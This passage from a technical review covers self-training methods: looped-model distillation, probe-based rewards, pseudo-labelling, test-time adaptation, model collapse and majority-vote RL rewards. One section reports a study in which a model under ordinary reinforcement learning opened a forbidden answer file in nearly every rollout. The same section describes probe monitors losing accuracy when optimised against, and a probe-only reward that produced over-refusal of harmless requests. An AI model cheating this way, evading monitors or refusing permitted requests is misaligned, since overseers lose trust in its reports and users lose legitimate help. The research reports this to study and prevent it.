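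The result also depends on the loop's design. This model feeds the original input back in at every pass. In a version that doesn't, training through one pass had no advantage over training through four. Ouro, a public looped model, also lacks this feature. After the same training, its four-pass score fell from 79.7% to 77.2%, even though its one-pass score rose.

The last pass can't learn anything from an identical frozen copy of itself. Zhang (2026), in *The Teacher Is Already Inside*, gets round this by extrapolating. If a token's probability has been rising from the first pass to the last, the teacher raises it further:

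teacher ∝ last^1.5 / first^0.5

Suppose the first pass gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09, so the second token becomes more likely than the first.

Zhang trained Ouro-1.4B-Thinking for 100 steps with each of several methods. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 61.2% to 63.7% with the extrapolated teacher, to 62.3% with GRPO and to 61.8% with a teacher shown the solution. All methods used the same number of rollouts, but each had only one training run, so the 1.4-point lead over GRPO is weak evidence that the extrapolated teacher is better. Its 2.5-point gain over the starting model is more encouraging, since it uses neither an answer key nor solutions.

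This teacher has to stay frozen. In an idealised calculation, recomputing it from the newly trained model multiplies the log ratio between the last pass and the original first pass by 1.5 each round. After five rounds the log ratio is 7.6 times its original size, and the model ends up choosing the token whose probability grew by the largest factor between passes, even if that token was very unlikely.

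### Rewards read from activations

Activations can also supply a score for behaviour. A linear probe turns an activation vector z into a single number:

score = v·z + b

Logistic regression finds v and b from labelled examples, such as activations from toxic and harmless answers. With v = (2, −1, 1) and b = −0.5, the vector (0.8, 0.1, −0.3) scores 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. Researchers use the labels to fit the probe, but the labels don't cover the new answers that appear during training, so they can't be used to check the probe's scores on those answers.

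Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to choose between a model's own replies. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of about 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, they marked the reply with the lowest probe reading as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones.

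The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier to choose the pairs lowered it to 11%, but the same classifier also measured the final toxicity, which favours that version. The probe could still detect toxicity after training, with an AUC of 0.98, and newly fitted probes reached 0.93.

Adding the probe's reading directly to the loss as a penalty worked less well. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced this only to 35%. With 100 test prompts and one training run, a difference of three points could easily be chance.

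The case for probes is stronger when the final answer doesn't reveal the misconduct. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact value was in a file the model was told not to open. A solution found in n attempts earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, whether or not the model had cheated.

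The researchers fitted a probe to activations from permitted and forbidden actions. They took the probe's highest reading in each rollout, converted it to standard deviations from the group average, and subtracted the result from the reward after multiplying it by a coefficient of up to 0.4. With a coefficient of 0.4, a rollout that cheats, solves the puzzle on the first attempt and has a reading 1.5 standard deviations above average gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest rollout that needs two attempts and has a reading half a standard deviation below average gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

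With ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With the penalty, cheating nearly vanished and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. Penalising a random direction in the activations didn't help, and discarding cheating rollouts worked with only one of three seeds.

The honest scores partly reflect a pattern in the puzzles, since the target was always the lowest number in the range. A test on chess puzzles, which weren't part of the training, avoids this problem. There, too, a forbidden file contained the answer:

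| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model being trained | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Optimising against a probe can stop it from measuring the behaviour it is meant to measure. Fel and colleagues therefore retested the original probe on held-out rollouts from before training, using the trained model's activations. Its balanced accuracy had been 98% (chance is 50%). It stayed between 87% and 90% when the probe's reading affected only the reward, but fell to 57% when gradients also passed through the reading. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

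They also used an internal score as the entire reward, this time to reduce harmful answers. On two models, the harmfulness score on a standard set of requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe stayed almost as accurate. But the models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests, and with longer training their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still earned a good score.

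## How do errors spread when a model labels its own data?

When a model trains on labels it gave to new examples, scattered errors tend to average out, but errors that share a pattern spread because the model learns the pattern and applies it to more examples. Keeping only the labels the model is confident in helps, but a set of labels can still be 97% right overall and mostly wrong for one class. Similar feedback can push a classifier towards giving every input the same answer. It can also make models trained on generated text lose rare content over many generations, unless real data stays in the training data.

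### Pseudo-labelling and altered inputs

Pseudo-labelling uses a small labelled set to exploit a large unlabelled one:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Predict a class for every unlabelled example.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, and treat them as true labels.
4. Train on both sets, then return to step 2.

With a threshold of 0.95, the loss on a newly kept example is at most −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, so the model learns little from it. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) gets a larger signal by altering the images. The model labels a flipped or slightly shifted copy, then is trained to predict the same label for a heavily distorted one. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 on the first copy and 0.60 on the second, the loss is 0.51. The distortions also add outside information, because their designers know that tilting an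 image of a cat doesn't change its label.

With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 58% for training on the labelled images alone. When both copies of each unlabelled image were only lightly altered, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing.

A higher confidence threshold gives the model fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels to train on. In one set of runs, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.25 raised the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 3.5% to 6.4%, and the test error from 4.8% to 6.4%. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 cut the share of wrong pseudo-labels to 2.1%, but the test error rose to 5.1%.

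### How 12 errors become 60

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 unlabelled photographs into cats, dogs, rabbits and foxes. Of its labels, 400 pass the confidence threshold, and 388 of those (97%) are correct. But if only 20 of the 400 are fox labels, and all 12 errors are ginger cats labelled as foxes, then 60% of the fox labels are wrong.

Retraining can spread this error. Suppose the 1,000 photographs include 60 ginger cats, of which 12 were labelled "fox" and 48 fell short of the threshold. The model learns from the 12 wrong labels that ginger fur means "fox", so in the next round all 60 cats may pass the threshold as foxes. If 30 real foxes pass too, two-thirds of the fox labels are now wrong. Yet if 800 photographs pass in total and the model makes no other errors, overall accuracy is still 92.5%. A few true fox labels may not be enough to stop this. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning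 with Online Power Tuning* (2025) warns that wrong pseudo-labels can outweigh the trusted labels of a minority group.

A single threshold also leaves difficult classes with few training examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, therefore lower the threshold for classes with few confident predictions:

threshold for a class = 0.95 × β/(2 − β)

Here β is the number of confident predictions for that class divided by the number for the most common one. If the model confidently labels 160 photographs as cats and 20 as foxes, β for foxes is 0.125 and the fox threshold falls to 0.06. With four classes, the top probability is always at least 0.25, so every photograph the model classifies as a fox now passes. That helps if the model's confidence on foxes has been too low, but here it would add more ginger cats mislabelled as foxes to the training data.

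On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 94.3% accuracy after 200,000 steps, while FixMatch had reached only 56.4% because it had learnt half the classes poorly. FlexMatch did worse on house-number images with 1,000 labels, where its error was 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for FixMatch. Some digits are rarer in that dataset, which probably kept their thresholds low even after the network had learnt them well.

### Confirmation bias, then and now

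In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured how a network overfits to its own wrong labels. With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images and batches of 100, an average batch contained about one true label. They tried guaranteeing 16 true labels per batch, and they tried mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence. The table gives the error on held-out images in per cent:

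| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| With mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| With both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Without these remedies, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training. The two remedies worked less well for a different network, which still had an error of 29.5% with 500 labels until the researchers added more random variation to the images and activations. Co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other, addresses the same problem.

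Starting from a pretrained model doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on six datasets where they do poorly without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model in two ways, LoRA and AdaptFormer, both of which train only a small number of added weights. They also tried a single round of self-training that kept every pseudo-label, however uncertain. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

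| Training | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| One round of self-training | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Same, labels averaged over both fine-tuning methods | 59.3 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 58.0 |
| Same, labels also averaged over both pretrained models | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

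FixMatch did worse than training without the unlabelled images in all four cases. Averaging the labels of several models worked best, presumably because their errors differ. In the last row, the DINOv2 student also learns from CLIP, so part of the gain comes from another model. Pseudo-labels can be much more accurate on tasks that suit the pretrained model. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) reports that in image segmentation, teachers built on DINOv2 label images far more accurately than older networks did.

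### When relabelling corrects errors

Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 bird images are labelled "dog". If the errors are random, a model that hasn't memorised the labels gives every bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". Replacing each label with the more probable class (a hard label) corrects all 400 errors, while using the full set of probabilities (a soft label) keeps the 0.4 for "dog". If the 400 mislabelled images are instead all the ducks, the model learns to label ducks "dog", and relabelling leaves the errors in place.

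Relabelling also needs a starting model that is right more often than wrong on each group of similar examples. Sohn and colleagues tested this by giving FixMatch one labelled image for each CIFAR-10 class. Median accuracy reached 78% when those images were typical of their classes, but accuracy stayed at 10%, the chance level, when they were outliers.

Finally, the classes have to form distinguishable groups. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) studies a case simple enough to analyse mathematically. The data form two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, and some of the labels are flipped at random. A linear classifier trains on these labels, relabels the data and trains again.

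With 40% of the labels flipped and at least ten examples per input dimension, three rounds of self-labeling brought the error close to that of training on correct labels. With fewer than 0.2 examples per dimension, even ten rounds helped little, because the first classifier was too poor to correct the labels. The gain was largest between these two amounts of data, because with plenty of data the first classifier is already good.

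When many labels were flipped, rounding to hard labels gave nearly all the benefit. Soft labels had a clearer advantage with little data or little noise, but the total gain there was small. When no labels were flipped, soft labels improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Replacing wrong labels therefore mattered more in this model than passing on fine differences in confidence. The result doesn't rule out the other explanations for self-distillation in deep networks.

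Too many rounds of self-labelling can destroy what the classifier has learnt. With a very strong penalty on large weights, each round multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which turns them towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. That direction separates the classes only if the difference between them stands out from the noise. If each class's centre is 1 unit from the midpoint between them and the noise has variance Δ, the classifier ends up guessing whenever there are fewer than Δ² examples per dimension (four when Δ = 2).

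Unequal class sizes cause another failure, in which the classifier assigns more and more examples to one class. Freezing its offset, the constant added to every score, after the first round largely prevented this. Takanami and colleagues also tested relabelling on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels wrong, training only the last layer of a pretrained network. One round improved accuracy by about 5 points at moderate dataset sizes and hardly at all at large ones.

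### Growing confidence at test time

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) also adapts a classifier to unlabelled inputs after deployment, by lowering the entropy of its predictions on each batch of test images. It adjusts only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of the weights. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating only the normalisation statistics. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

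Like rounding, lowering entropy favours the class that already has the highest probability. For the photograph with a probability of 0.72 for "cat", one step of size 1 on the scores raises it to 0.81. *CAMA* (2026) proves that such steps always widen the top class's lead. If every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. When L is 0.1, the average probability is at least 0.90.

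Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found that the outcome depends on how skewed the predictions are before adaptation. They tested a tumour classifier from one hospital on images from two others, and an ImageNet classifier on photographs with simulated fog:

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
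| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, lowering the entropy corrected a moderate skew. At hospital 5, more than half of the tumour images had already moved to the "normal" side of the classifier's boundary. Adaptation grouped them with the normal images and moved the remaining tumour images to that side too.

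Their remedy divides each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of all predictions that go to the image's predicted class. With 1,000 classes, an image predicted as "geyser" gets a weight of 0.004 if 25.5% of predictions are geysers, while an image whose predicted class gets 0.1% of predictions has a weight of 1. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, accuracy was 31.4% without adaptation, 32.2% with Tent and 48.8% with this reweighting. SAR, which *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes, reached 36.7% by skipping uncertain images and favouring solutions that are stable under small changes to the model's parameters.

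Reweighting assumes that the true classes are about equally common. When a single class dominated each batch, reweighting at its default setting did worse than Tent on a second network (42.2% against 53.0%). The same problem could arise in a clinic where tumours are rare. *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that weaker starting models are also more likely to collapse.

### Model collapse over generations

Language models can also pass on errors over a longer cycle, when one model's output becomes training data for the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines model collapse as an error much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to accumulated errors from finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

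Finite sampling alone can remove rare phrases from a model's training data. If a phrase occurs in one passage in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. If none does, a successor trained only on those passages has no example to learn it from, and neither do later generations. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises work from 2024 which found that rare events disappear in this way and the models' behaviour narrows. The problem may not show after a single round, such as the fine-tuning on unchecked code samples described earlier.

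Keeping real data changes the result. Suppose each generation estimates how common the phrase is from a new sample of fixed size, and call the variance of one sample's estimate 1. The variance then builds up as follows:

| Training data | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | Grows until the phrase disappears or is in every passage |
| 10% fresh real data, 90% model output | 4.6 | 5.3 |
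| The original real data plus all output so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Fresh data keeps pulling the estimate back towards the truth. Accumulating data instead limits the effect of each new error. The tenth sample makes up only a tenth of the total, so its error adds 1/100 of the variance it would add if the model were trained on that sample alone. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions, and that stability also depends on the quality of the first model.

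Preventing runaway errors is easier than matching the accuracy that real data would give. After ten generations, the accumulated set is ten times its original size and the variance is 1.5, whereas the same amount of real data would have reduced it to 0.1. This difference helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference to whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as more data is added. If a fixed share of the data is biased, a larger dataset reduces the random error but leaves the bias. In experiments with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the distribution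 remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

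## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores even when the reward measures only how sure the model is or how often its answers agree. Early in training, such a reward can work as well as one based on correct answers. In longer runs on hundreds or more problems, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls, because training strengthens whatever answers the model already prefers. Runs on small training sets have not collapsed this way so far. In tests on three models, using true labels for a fifth of the examples and discarding doubtful ones closed more than half of the gap with fully labeled training.

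### Five rewards that need no answers

Computing a pass rate requires a checker that knows the right answer, but the five rewards that He and colleagues compare require only the model's outputs. Suppose the model writes T tokens in reply to a question. At position t, π_t is its probability distribution over the next token, H(π_t) is the entropy of that distribution, and y_t is the token it wrote. U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

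| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N rollouts, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ π_t) |
| Low token entropy | −(1/T) Σ_t H(π_t) |
| Average log probability | (1/T) Σ_t ln π_t(y_t) |
| Sequence probability | Π_t π_t(y_t) |

If a model with a four-token vocabulary assigned probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02 at one position, that position would contribute 0.78 to self-certainty and −0.81 to the entropy reward. If the model then wrote the most probable token, the position would contribute −0.33 to the average log probability.

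The last two rewards, sequence probability and average log probability, can rank answers of different lengths differently. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.95 per token has a sequence probability of 0.36, while a 100-token answer with 0.98 per token has 0.13, so the short answer gets the higher reward under sequence probability. Their average log probabilities are −0.05 and −0.02, so the long answer gets the higher reward under that measure.

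### The early gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used what they called test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions, without the answers, before scoring it on the same test. The model wrote 64 answers to each question. The most common final answer became the label, and GRPO trained the model on 32 of the 64. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. The average also covers AMC (another mathematics competition) and GPQA (science questions).

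| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 33.8 → 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

After Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one test, its scores on the others rose too. Gains were much smaller on GPQA than in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's GPQA score fell by 1.4 points.

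A model trained on its own majority vote can become more accurate than the original model's vote, even though that vote supplied the first labels. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a vote over 1,024 answers before training and 68.1% with single answers afterwards. (They give the test as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the AMC score in Zuo and colleagues.) The labels can improve during training because training on any question updates the same weights, so progress on some questions can turn a wrong majority into a right one on others.

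A wrong vote can also produce many correct rewards. Suppose eight rollouts contain the right answer once, one wrong answer three times, and four other wrong answers once each. The three matching wrong answers are rewarded and the right answer gets zero, so those four rewards are incorrect. The other four wrong answers correctly get zero, so half of the rewards are correct.

### Random rewards as a control

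A model's scores can rise even when the reward contains no useful information. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

A random reward raises each answer's probability as often as it lowers it, so something else must make some of the changes last. One candidate is clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.10 can rise only to 0.12, while one at 0.90 can rise to 1. Clipping may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, such as reasoning by writing code. According to a rival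 account in the review, this bias toward likely tokens is too small to matter, and the strength of the starting model explains the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random-reward training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether prior exposure mattered by using newly generated calculations that no model could have seen. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones and collapsed with inverted ones.

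Memorised tests probably don't explain all the gains from uninformative rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of reasoning task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. A prompt can thus bring out useful behaviour, and random updates sometimes reinforce it.

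Given these controls, Qwen2.5-Math's gains on older tests are weak evidence that a majority vote supplies good labels. Llama's 15.1-point gain on MATH-500 is stronger evidence because random rewards did little for Llama models, although the experiments used different set-ups.

### How the vote sharpens the model

The sharpening formula given earlier, which describes the effect of a majority reward on one problem, follows from a short calculation. Let p be the majority answer's share of the rollouts at the start of a round, and q its share at the end. Every rollout with that answer earns 1, so the expected reward is q. A penalty of strength β applies to the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. Shifting probability between rollouts that earn the same reward would add to the penalty and gain nothing, so the only thing left to choose is q. Training therefore maximises

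q − β[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The slope is zero when

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

Each round thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.72 when β = 1:

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 0.97 |

The majority answer's share grows in the same way whether that answer is right or wrong. To check that real training, which takes smaller steps, goes in the predicted direction, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed. Its share began between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps and exceeded 98% after 50 steps. They only sketch how the argument extends to the other rewards, and self-certainty doesn't fit the sketch.

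The share keeps growing because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. If the penalty always applied to the distance from the original model, the best share would stay at 0.80. But this protection requires a strong penalty. The experiments used a strength of 0.005, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200, and the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a less probable answer may win by chance in a small sample. More rollouts make chance errors rarer. But when the model's most probable answer is wrong, more rollouts make a wrong vote more likely, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies.

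### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on three competitions. When rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts for which the vote and the true answer give the same reward, also fell.

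Tuning changed when the model collapsed but rarely prevented the collapse. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates made the model collapse within 20 steps, because the rewards soon came from an outdated version of it. The model collapsed within 180 steps when the vote used 32 rollouts and within 220 when it used 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote is more reliable, but it also pushes the model more strongly towards the majority. With the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

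The five rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Sequence probability | Answers become too short |
| Low token entropy, average log probability | Text becomes repetitive |

The formulas explain the second and third rows. Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, so short answers score best. Repeating a phrase adds tokens that the model can predict almost perfectly, which improves a score averaged over tokens.

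He et al. conclude that every such reward leads to a rise and then a fall. Their evidence is weaker for self-certainty, which stayed stable in their tuning runs regardless of the number of rollouts but improved the model little. It may collapse in longer runs.

In another experiment, the model was trained separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with average log probability as the reward. It was judged by the answer it gave when it always chose the most probable token. On 22 problems, training did not change whether that answer was right and only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

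Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each separately. In every case, the model began to solve two problems outside the training set. This was a favourable test, though, because those two problems had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment.

### Small sets survive and large ones fail

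The size of the training set affected stability more than most of the tuning did. He et al. trained the same model on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same pattern.

Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse. The model went through the set of 32 problems 600 times but the set of 16,384 only about once. After 600 steps on the 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. The researchers suggest that the model memorises a few answers when trained on the small set and changes its general behaviour when trained on a larger one.

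A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on every problem, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen, so correct labels can't explain the gain. As with random rewards, the model may have learnt something general, such as a consistent format for its answers. Earlier work cited in the paper attributes the early gains from these rewards to format.

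### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

The sharpening formula covers one problem at a time, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces the effect to weights that all the problems share. For example, a preference for short answers or for a particular number affects every problem, so every problem's reward can strengthen it.

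The theory begins with one problem that has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability p and samples three rollouts, and those that agree with the majority earn a reward of 1. A rewarded A raises the log odds of A in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded B lowers them in proportion to p. An A earns the reward unless both of the other rollouts are B, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)². The chance for a B is 1 − p². The average push, called the drift, is

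p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p)[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

It is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4, and it peaks at 0.096 when p = 0.79. Without intervention, the model's answers to each problem shift towards the majority answer for that problem.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half, and that all the problems share one weight that moves every answer towards A. The pushes on this weight cancel. If random variation raises the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the drifts become +0.057 and −0.039, so the shared weight moves further towards A. If the two groups start at 0.9 and 0.1 instead, a similar rise to 0.91 and 0.11 gives drifts of +0.067 and −0.076, which push the weight back. In this model, a shared bias grows only while enough problems have probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79.

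The outcome depends on a race. The weights peculiar to one problem receive only 1/N of the training signal from N problems, while the shared weight receives a contribution from all of them. With more problems, each takes longer to become confident, and the shared bias has longer to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F₀])

Here δ is the size of the chance nudge, λ measures how strongly the shared weight affects each problem, F₀ is the initial size of the drift, and F* is its maximum, 0.096. In simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems, compared with 536 in the simulation. Doubling λ would cut the threshold to roughly a quarter. The match with the 512 problems in the language-model experiments is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ for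 the simulation and did not measure it in a language model.

### The test on a small Transformer

Ding also tested the idea on a real network, a tiny Transformer that received six digits and had to say whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on true labels and then on its own majority votes. In one set of experiments, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. The collapsed networks gave the same answer to every question, so their accuracy fell to 50%.

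A second version of the network reversed its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped, so any change that moved all answers in the same direction cancelled out. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias back in. This is good evidence that moving all answers in the same direction can cause the collapse.

The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. A simulation based on measurements before training was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network had almost no predicted growth in the shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The measurements became outdated in some networks because the links between problems changed during training. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

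The most direct remedy was a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In all 24 runs with a large enough bonus, this kept the network from giving the same answer to everything. But accuracy stayed close to chance, because the network settled on another rule unrelated to the task.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, described earlier, Wilson, Huang and Huang found that wrong majority votes behave much like random errors and largely cancel across a batch. This finding is compatible with this theory, because adding up many updates preserves whatever they have in common, whether that is a sound method or an irrelevant habit.

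### Removing wrong votes and buying true labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on true answers, on majority votes, or on majority votes with the wrong ones left out. When the models were trained on all the votes, performance rose briefly and then fell sharply. The votes had been growing less accurate before the fall. Leaving out the wrong votes kept training stable. This identifies wrong votes as a cause, but leaving them out isn't a practical remedy because finding every wrong vote requires knowing every true answer.

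A cheaper approach is to buy true answers where they would change training most. The researchers measure this with the corrective advantage gap, the distance between the list of GRPO advantages under the true answer and the list under the vote. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, two are right and two give other wrong answers:

| Rollouts | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the true answer |
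|---|---|---|
| Four with the popular wrong answer | +1 | −0.58 |
| Two with the right answer | −1 | +1.73 |
| Two with other wrong answers | −1 | −0.58 |

The gap is the square root of the summed squared differences over all eight rollouts, which comes to 5.0. If no rollout had been right, the true advantages would all be zero and the gap would be 2.8. The measure is therefore higher for problems that the model can sometimes solve but usually gets wrong.

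Computing the gap also requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether a vote is right, using the model's activations, the lengths of its answers and how the votes divide. A second estimates the gap for the doubtful problems. CARE buys labels for the 20% of problems with the largest predicted gaps, keeps the most reliable votes (10% or 25% of problems, depending on the model) and drops everything else. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests:

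| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest actual gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels for a random fifth of the examples barely helped while wrong votes remained in the other four-fifths. Even choosing by the actual gaps did worse than CARE, which suggests that much of the gain comes from dropping doubtful votes. In separate runs, models trained only on the purchased labels did better than models that also trained on all the remaining votes. The choice of labels also matters, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice. CARE took about 8%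 more training time than random labelling.

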